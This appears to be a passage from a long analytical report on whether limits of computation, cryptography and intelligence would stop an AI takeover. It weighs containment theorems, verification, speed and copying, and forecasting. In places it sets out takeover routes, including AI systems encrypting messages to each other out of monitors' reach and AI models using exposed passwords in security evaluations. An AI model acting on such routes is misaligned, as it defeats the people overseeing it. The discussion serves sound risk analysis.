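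The evidence seemed to support them. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that reduced the time from about 2<sup>*n*</sup> to about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup> steps, times the length of the list of rules. For 100 variables, this cut the exponential factor from about 10³⁰ to about 10²¹, but the time still grew exponentially.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had independently proved the hypothesis false. Cook quotes the new bound from a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali. For every number ε above zero, however small, there is a method that solves any 3-SAT problem with *n* variables and *m* rules in at most

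*C*<sub>ε</sub> (*n* + *m* + 1)<sup>*c*<sub>ε</sub></sup> 2<sup>ε*n*</sup>

steps. *C*<sub>ε</sub> and *c*<sub>ε</sub> are constants that depend only on ε. If somebody proposes a value of *s* for the hypothesis, a method with a smaller ε will eventually beat it, so no value of *s* can be right.

This does not settle P versus NP, because there is a great deal of room between exponential growth and growth by a fixed power. For example, the function 2<sup>√*n*</sup> eventually grows more slowly than 2<sup>ε*n*</sup> for every ε, but faster than every fixed power of *n*:

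| Number of steps | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 2<sup>√*n*</sup> | 1,024 | 10³⁰ |
| 2<sup>*n*/10</sup> | 1,024 | 10³⁰¹ |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

A method that solved 3-SAT in time that grew like the second row would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it would not put 3-SAT in P because it would still take more than polynomial time.

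The discovery brings no practical speed-up either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of the Technical University of Vienna worked out from OpenAI's paper that even the better of its two versions of the new method tries every setting on any problem with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method outperforms trying every setting only above 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables.

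### Conjectured limits and proved limits

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had looked like a firm limit for 27 years. Researchers had used it to show that, if it was true, many other problems had no fast solution. Their reasoning is still valid, but it no longer shows that those problems are hard. Anyone who cited the hypothesis in September 2026 as a bound on every possible intelligence would have been wrong, although the bound was never going to affect what real computers could do.

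Problems can also turn out to be harder than conjectured. The usual way to multiply two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians have known since the late 1960s that better methods need a smaller power of *n*, and many expected the lowest possible power to be 2. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that some colleagues were extremely confident the answer was 2. He had doubted it because nobody had a strong argument either way.

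This proved limit applies to AI because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying such tables. For tables with 10,000 rows, *n*³ is 10¹² and *n*<sup>9/4</sup> is 10⁹. If constants are ignored, even a superintelligence could reduce the computation by a factor of at most about a thousand compared with the usual method. The constants may be so large that the real reduction is much smaller.

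Other conjectures turn out to be right. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for combining the numbers in a table that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to calculate, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of his conjecture on 23 November 2026. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon.

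Proving the conjecture that P ≠ NP would establish a hard limit on computation. But it would not establish the difficulty of the typical problems an AI has to solve, so it would not make a takeover any less feasible.

### Would hard cryptography stop an attacker?

Encryption is the most practical use of hard problems. A message encrypted with a good cipher is easy to decrypt with the secret key but would take far too long to decrypt without it. If no intelligence could break the cipher, an AI could not read protected messages, forge signatures or take over systems that obey only signed commands.

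Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, introduce P versus NP by warning that a solution would put "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets" at risk. That is true of a practical method for solving NP problems, which would break nearly all encryption, but not of a proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, explains that such a proof is necessary to show that cryptography based on hard problems is secure, but is not enough. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that were consistent with what theorists knew. In one of them, P and NP are different, but hard problems are so rare that nobody can find them when they need a cipher. Encryption requires problems that are hard nearly every time, and nobody has proved that such problems exist.

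AI has already weakened some of the assumptions that cryptography relies on. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public and have kept the methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

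The weaknesses do not affect those newer standards, which the US government's standards institute chose to resist future quantum computers. An Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on them, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> operations. A panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", a term for methods that are better in theory but need far too much computation to use. The panel recommended combining ciphers based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery could not break them all. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) concludes that present systems are less secure than people had expected and will stay secure for less time.

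No possible intelligence could break a one-time pad, a cipher in which the sender combines the message, letter by letter, with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. If the message has three letters, it could be YES, RUN or any other combination, and exactly one key fits each possibility. An interceptor can't tell which key is right, even with unlimited time.

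The Soviet Union used one-time pads for its most secret messages during the Second World War. In 1942 the pads' producers printed thousands of pages twice, which later let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. This was consistent with Shannon's theorem, which guarantees secrecy only if no page is reused.

Attackers usually get around encryption instead of breaking it. In 2014, for example, programmers discovered the Heartbleed bug, which let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The encryption itself was sound, but the software failed to check the length of a message. Other attackers use exposed passwords, as some AI models did in the 2026 security evaluations, and encryption doesn't stop someone who has the right password.

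Strong cryptography blocks some routes to a takeover. A weapon that accepts only properly signed commands is much safer than one that doesn't, because an attacker would have to reach the people or machines that hold the keys. But AI systems could also encrypt their messages to one another, and the people monitoring them would find that encryption just as hard to break.

### Computational irreducibility

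A process can be hard to predict even when its rules are simple and its starting state is known exactly. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, popularized the idea in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

Two of his examples start with a single black cell in the middle of a row of white cells. A rule then determines each row from the one before it. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. A mathematician can work out, without drawing any rows, that row 1,024 contains exactly two black cells, 1,024 places to either side of the starting cell.

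Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The column below the starting cell begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram concluded from experiments that no shortcut exists, but he did not prove it. In 2019 he offered a prize for a proof that finding the colour of a distant cell in this column always takes at least as many steps as the cell's distance from the start. Since the 1960s, however, theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut.

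If the world is full of irreducible processes, an AI can't work out the result of every plan by thought alone. In some cases it would have to let events happen and watch. No AI can skip the steps of an irreducible process, but a computer can perform them much faster than a person. It can run a million rows of Rule 30 in the time a person needs to draw a few. The limit is more serious for a war or an economy, because simulating every person in detail would need far more information and computing power than anyone has.

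Even irreducible systems have features that are easy to predict. A mechanic can calculate the pressure in a tyre without following every molecule of air. Wolfram calls such cases pockets of reducibility, and science consists largely of finding them. A more intelligent agent would presumably find more of them, as AI models have already done in weather forecasting.

In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Wolfram emphasised that, because of irreducibility, no one can foresee everything a powerful computational system will do. He also questioned whether AI systems would develop the kind of goals Yudkowsky fears. In his view, nature already performs computations as sophisticated as any mind's, and people live among them without understanding them in detail.

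Yudkowsky argued that AI systems much more capable than humans would probably pursue goals that conflict with human survival. He has long used chess to explain why unpredictable behaviour can have a predictable result. A spectator who could predict every move of the best chess program would play as well as it does, but even one who can't predict any of its moves can be confident that it will beat an amateur.

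The chess example is the stronger argument about capability, because programs beat people at chess without being able to search the whole game. Wolfram's comparison with nature is less reassuring than it sounds, since a storm doesn't adjust its path when people build a sea wall, as an AI might. His doubts about goals are more substantial, but they concern what an AI would want, which irreducibility can't settle. Irreducibility makes it harder to guarantee that an AI is safe or to justify a detailed prediction of disaster.

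### Can people contain a program they cannot predict?

The theorems that restrict an AI also restrict anyone trying to control it. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine the best case, in which people have a perfect definition of harm and want a program that checks a superintelligence before it acts. They call the superintelligence containable if a control strategy stops it whenever it would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. They then prove that no such strategy works for every program:

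1. Suppose that a checker could always determine whether a program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and build a new one that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever halts, harms humans.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every T, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a control strategy that must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. An operator could instead refuse to run any program that nobody has shown to be safe. This would block many harmless programs but let no harmful ones through, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

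The proof also depends on programs having unlimited time to run, so it counts a program as harmful even if the harm would come only after a trillion years of calculation. If the operators stop every program after a fixed number of steps, the halting problem no longer applies, because they could in principle simulate that many steps beforehand. They would still have to know how the program's actions would affect people. That is probably the greater difficulty, but it comes from ignorance about the world rather than from Turing's or Rice's theorems.

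Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment is by comparing it with a puzzle about very small programs called busy beavers. A busy beaver is a program that leaves the most marks on its tape among all programs of its size that eventually halt. No general method can identify all busy beavers. In 2016, the busy beaver among machines with five working states was still unknown, and about forty candidates remained unresolved. In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the longest-running machine of this size halts after 47,176,870 steps. Their work settled every case in that class, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

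Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion without using Turing's theorem. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is smarter. People therefore can't consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals.

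This argument limits only what the weaker side can predict. A superintelligence might predict people quite well while they could not predict it, so if this limit affects a takeover at all, it makes one easier. However, Yampolskiy's conclusion covers exact actions, and people can often be sure of limits on what something will do without knowing exactly what it will do. For example, a guard can check that a prisoner's door is locked without knowing what the prisoner will think about next year.

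Programmers can apply this idea by writing programs designed to be checked. Rice's theorem rules out a checking method that works for every program, but a defender who refuses to run most programs doesn't need one. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. A proof of this kind can show, for example, that one part of a system cannot change another part's memory.

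Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and reject it. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say that a superintelligence would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the whole world as its input. They are right that nobody can verify a statement like "this system will never harm anyone" in the same way as a statement about a program's memory. Present AI systems are also particularly hard to check, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose. But verification could still be useful, because engineers could leave the AI itself unverified and check the narrower systems around it, such as the software that controls its access to networks, laboratories and weapons.

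In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AIs could write such software and supply a proof with it. People would need only a small, reliable program to check the proof, and would not have to understand it or trust the AI that wrote it. The work on 3-SAT shows that this is possible in mathematics. Impagliazzo describes the first version of OpenAI's result as completely unreadable, although the proof-checking program Lean had verified it (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*).

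Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so verification is a rare case in which hard problems help the less intelligent side. Its weakness is that a proof covers only the properties written in the specification. For example, a proof that a program can't send data over a network offers no protection if an operator reads the program's output and carries out its suggestions.

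## How much room is there above human intelligence?

The limits of logic apply to people and machines alike, so they leave open how much better than a person a machine could become. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, but that limit is enormously higher than what a brain seems to need. We know less about whether more computation would bring greater intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no mind can be of a higher kind than ours, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines will never even equal us.

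### The physical limits of computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, a limit now called Landauer's principle. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell no longer shows which value it held. But the basic laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere. It ends up as heat, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms. At room temperature, the principle limits one watt of power to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

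Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but not for computing in general. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information because their inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that such steps need not use up any energy in principle. In practice, every computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

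Energy also limits speed. Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined *E* = *mc*² with quantum uncertainty to get a limit of *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer, where *h* is Planck's constant. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin instead:

1. A system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least *πħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is *h*/2*π*.
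2. A logical operation, such as turning a 0 into a 1, is a change of this kind.
3. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/*πħ* operations a second.

One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

The Bekenstein bound limits the memory of a system of radius *R* and energy *E* to 2*πRE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, or about 10⁴² bits for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere. Lloyd estimates that a computer of that mass and volume could hold far less, about 10³¹ bits.

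Nobody expects to build such a machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased a bit, Landauer's principle would require 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times the power humanity uses. For computers that erase information, as nearly all present ones do, the energy supply would therefore limit speed well before Bremermann's limit did.

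### How much computation does a brain need?

Researchers usually express the computing power of a brain in FLOP/s, the number of simple arithmetic operations a computer would need to perform each second to match it. The estimates that AI Impacts collected differ by a factor of 10³²:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's estimate of 1958 | 10¹¹ |
| Scaling up from the work done by the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
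| Number of synapses times the rate at which neurons fire | 10¹²–10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ |
| More complicated behaviour inside each neuron | 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other small structures | About 10²¹ |
| The brain's energy use and Landauer's principle | 10²²–10²³ |
| Random motion of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several of these methods. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative, because neuroscientists do not agree on them.

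The last row of the table exceeds what Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could do. This is to be expected, since a brain weighs more than a kilogram, and a computer that copied it molecule by molecule would need to be larger than the brain. But a programmer can imitate a pocket calculator perfectly without simulating its electrons, and most neuroscientists expect that thinking can likewise be imitated without simulating every molecule.

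If Carlsmith's figure is about right, physics leaves enormous room. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform at most 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations a second, enough for 350 billion brains.

### Why spare computing power is not enough

In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, hundreds of times Carlsmith's central figure. It could not think like a person, because nobody had the software. Carlsmith points out that a computer also needs enough memory, and must move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Finding the software takes computation too. He mentions an image-recognition program that needed about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify a single picture.

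Extra computing power also doesn't automatically produce better decisions. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that tried every possible move would need 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. With 10²⁵ times as much, the ratio between Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter and Carlsmith's for the brain, it could look only about 16 moves further, eight for each player. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of search fails in nearly every field that matters, including chess. Progress came from better methods, such as learning to recognise which moves are worth examining.

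The human brain runs on 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible thinker had these same limits, though physics doesn't guarantee that better methods of thinking remain to be found.

### Are people already universal explainers?

Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks that in one important sense there is no room above human intelligence. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, asked him why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. His argument goes roughly like this:

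1. A brain can run any program that a computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits by using the same technology that makes computers fast.
3. If some special part of a brain were responsible for, say, mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the other parts could replace it.
4. No idea is therefore permanently beyond people but within the reach of some other mind.

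The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch disagrees. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain, and that believing in truths only superhuman minds could grasp is much like believing in the supernatural.

Patel objected that people differ greatly in what they manage to understand. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and many of them could not add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the differences come from knowledge, interests and culture, except in people with brain damage. He cited relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel then pointed out that identical twins raised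 apart have similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that parents may respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he could not name the trait, and his answer would fit almost any result.

They also disagreed about a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Patel saw this as a limited form of creativity and suggested that human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to a very sophisticated inherited program.

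The first step of Deutsch's argument establishes less than it appears to. Suppose a phone performs ten billion operations to choose a chess move. A person doing them by hand at one a second would need more than 300 years, and would find an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Deutsch does distinguish explaining from merely computing, but then the claim that people can explain everything needs separate support. That claim is hard to test, because nobody can list the explanations that people are unable to think of.

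### Speed, memory and copying

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument does little to rule out a takeover. Sotala describes Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing organisation, and a quality one has a vastly more capable kind of mind. Deutsch's argument excludes only the quality form, and conquerors such as Cortés have never needed a higher kind of mind than the rulers they defeated.

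An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days. Deutsch proposes that people speed up their own thinking with the same technology. That would help if people and AIs could speed up at the same time, but an AI's operators can move it to faster computers, while nobody knows how to make a brain run a hundred times as fast. Patel also doubted that people could easily increase the speed and memory of their brains.

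Copying may be an even greater advantage. An AI has to learn a skill only once, because every copy starts with the same skill and memories. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes each makes to its internal numbers.

Copies are also likely to become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of computation for a fixed task falls by three quarters every year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. They caution that more advanced systems might need far more computation, and that both sides in a contest such as cyber-defence might spend their savings on running more AI.

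None of this shortens an experiment. But Karnofsky argued that many human-level AI workers acting together might be able to seize power by numbers alone. Greater speed and perfect copying would make them more dangerous. A takeover therefore does not require AI to have thoughts that no human could understand.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

A more radical objection is that machines will never reach the human level at all. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that this is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe runs an AI company and Smith is a philosopher. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

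1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as humans.
2. The only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems, which include living things and turbulent fluids.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
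6. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

They then extend the argument to takeover. An AI that improved itself beyond human control would at first need people's help. It would have to persuade them to work towards complicated goals, and only a general intelligence could do that.

When Landgrebe and Smith say "impossible", they mean that no solution can exist, just as no program can solve the halting problem, and not merely that present technology is inadequate. They compare a general AI to a perpetual motion machine, and think that even a crow's intelligence is out of reach. In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

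The second premise is probably the weakest. Developers built language models by adjusting billions of numbers until a program became good at predicting text, and many other abilities followed, all without starting from a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject such alternatives because, they argue, a useful general AI would have to cope with the human world as well as people do. That is a demanding standard for what the machine can do, but it leaves open how engineers might build it.

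The third premise is confused, because a model can behave like a system without predicting what that system will do. A weather model can simulate a realistic storm for a date three months away, but it can't predict whether that storm will happen. AI Impacts thinks that chaos would make even the best possible copy of a brain diverge from the original within about a second. The copy might still be just as clever, but it would have different thoughts, as the original might have if a few molecules had moved differently. Evolution also produced brains without using a mathematical model.

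Deutsch's work directly answers the fourth premise. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate any physical object in any level of detail. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics, so they need to explain why this principle would not apply to the brain.

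But the principle guarantees only that a suitable program exists. It doesn't show how to find the program or how long it would take to run. Biologists have known the connections among the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, since 1986, but AI Impacts pointed out in 2023 that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the worm, partly for lack of funding. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that emulating a human brain is hopelessly difficult in practice, but they have not shown that it is mathematically impossible, or that nobody can build an intelligent machine in another way.

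A simpler reason the comparison with perpetual motion fails is that no one has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, while more than eight billion people are physical systems with human intelligence.

Progress in AI has also weakened the book's case. In 2022 Smith dismissed the more convincing outputs of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as "clever parlor tricks". He accepted that machine learning could outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but not that it could work out the rules of an open environment. One chapter of the book argues that conversation machines are doomed to fail, but AI systems now converse fluently on almost any subject. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has also converted 500,000 lines of a program called Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel,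 and drafted repairs for them.

These achievements show that AI can do much of what Landgrebe and Smith thought required an emulated brain. They do not strictly refute the conclusion, because no AI copes with every part of the world that people live in, and no robot can survive for years in the woods as a crow does. But an AI could be dangerous without meeting Landgrebe and Smith's definition of general intelligence.

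### Headroom in games

Games offer the clearest measurements of how far people are from the best possible performance. In checkers, people were already close. Marion Tinsley, probably the best player ever, lost only seven games in a career of about 45 years. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no superintelligence could do much better than Tinsley.

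Chess has far more headroom. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, while the best programs have ratings of about 3,600. The two scales are not strictly comparable. If they were, the standard formula would give Carlsen an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(3,600 − 2,882)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.016

or fewer than two points in a hundred games, with a draw counting as half a point. Yet the best programs may not be far from the ceiling themselves. From the normal starting position they nearly always draw with one another, so the organisers of computer tournaments choose unbalanced openings to produce winners. An advantage can therefore be overwhelming in practice even when the ceiling is not far above it.

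DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. The next year, AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none after playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days.

However, a program can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat it failed to detect. Researchers had discovered this weakness by training another program to search for flaws. People facing a hostile AI might find similar flaws, but they would need a chance to practise against it first.

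### Headroom in mathematics

The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by the research group Epoch AI, are hard even for professional mathematicians. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

This progress is impressive, but it shows little about how much room there is above human intelligence, because the people who wrote the test already knew the answers. It also doesn't show how long such progress can last. Landgrebe and Smith quote AI researcher Yann LeCun's warning that "the first part of a sigmoid looks a lot like an exponential", meaning that growth which is about to level off can look as if it will continue for ever.

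Problems that people have tried and failed to solve are better evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the most is five, which happens when the points form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*).

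The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a precise limit on how far the prime numbers can stray from their average pattern. Anthropic's proof of the generalised version, released in November 2026, also settles the original. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI proofs about the equations of fluid flow and the advantages of quantum computers, and the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

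In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions or partial progress on 372 math problems. Human mathematicians were evidently well below the highest level of ability possible. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from the quantity of work it did, since a company can run a model on thousands of problems at once. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), says the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made no publishable progress on more than nine-tenths of them.

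The results are also compatible with Deutsch's view, since people have so far been able to understand what AI discovered. Mathematicians could follow the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and they turned the unreadable first version of OpenAI's work on 3-SAT into a simpler proof. In a struggle for power, however, who makes a discovery first might matter more than whether others can understand it later.

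### Where answers are hard to check

Mathematics and board games have exact rules, and checking the results takes little computation. A system can therefore make many attempts, keep the successes and learn from them. Even if only one attempted proof in a thousand is right, a program such as Lean will identify it.

This method breaks down quickly when the checker is unreliable. Suppose a system makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. It will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. More attempts would not improve these odds, so someone would have to find a better checker.

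Human experts have the same difficulty. In the research on expertise that Sotala cites, mathematicians perform well, but court judges, parole officers and people who select staff do not. Much of the work of the last three groups is judging what a person will do, and they may not learn of a mistake for years, if ever. An AI trained on their decisions might learn to repeat their errors.

AI success in one field has not always carried over to another. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then tried to adapt it to advise on cancer treatment, with disappointing results. Current models learn from a much wider range of material than Watson did, so the precedent is not decisive. But treatment choices are harder to check than quiz answers, because a doctor never finds out what the other treatment would have done for the same patient.

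There may be a lot of room above human performance in these messier fields too. Poor feedback keeps human experts well below the best possible performance, and an AI that could follow millions of cases to their outcomes might find patterns that no judge or doctor ever sees. It is uncertain how much better than people an AI could do, because the information needed to answer many of the questions in these fields may not exist.

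Software lies somewhere in between. Programmers and hackers both get quick feedback, so AI's success in mathematics is a fairly good guide to what it might achieve in hacking. That success is a much poorer guide to how well an AI could judge the loyalty of generals before a coup.

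## Can world events be forecast much better than experts forecast them?

To seize power, an AI might have to predict many things about people and politics, such as whether a general will stay loyal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The essay treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They were most confident that AI would not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools, and they made a similar prediction about persuasion.

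Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may already be close to the irreducible error in political forecasting, which is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the available information. Computers can play chess far better than people because human limitations are severe in chess, but they think most of the remaining error in political forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves. If they are right, even the best possible forecaster could do only slightly better than people do now.

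### The Brier score and irreducible error

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance and a minister's resignation a 30 per cent chance. The ceasefire happens and the minister stays:

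- Ceasefire: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Resignation: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is 0.065, and lower is better. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

Now suppose that the best possible use of the available information would give an event a probability of *q*. A forecaster who says *p* has an expected score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

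The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)² is the error due to poor judgement. If *q* is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21. An overconfident one who says 90 per cent can expect 0.25, the same score as one who always says 50 per cent.

Missing information is a different problem, because it raises the irreducible error itself. Suppose a private letter would change the probability of an event from 70 per cent to either 90 or 50 per cent, with equal chance. Reading it lowers a forecaster's expected irreducible error from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The best possible score therefore depends on what a forecaster can find out as well as on the event. Some of the error would remain for any agent, because it comes from chaos or from measurements that nobody can make.

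Nobody can observe *q* for an event that happens only once, such as an election, so researchers have to use the accuracy of different forecasters to infer how low the error could go.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. He collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and compared them with what happened. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Simple rules, such as assuming that the present trend would continue, did at least as well as most of the experts. The experts' accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and was close to chance for events about five years away.

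Politics seems to be more predictable than the experts' poor results, published in 2005, might suggest. In 2011 Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency had set up. They recruited thousands of volunteers and found that the best 2 per cent, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly kept forecasting well in later years. The superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were about events 100 days ahead. Working in teams also made forecasters more accurate.

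Much of the error that had looked like chance therefore came from poor judgement. That is a reason to be cautious about claims that today's best forecasters have reached the limit. But most of the tournament's questions concerned the next year or less, so its results don't show that anyone can forecast events far beyond five years.

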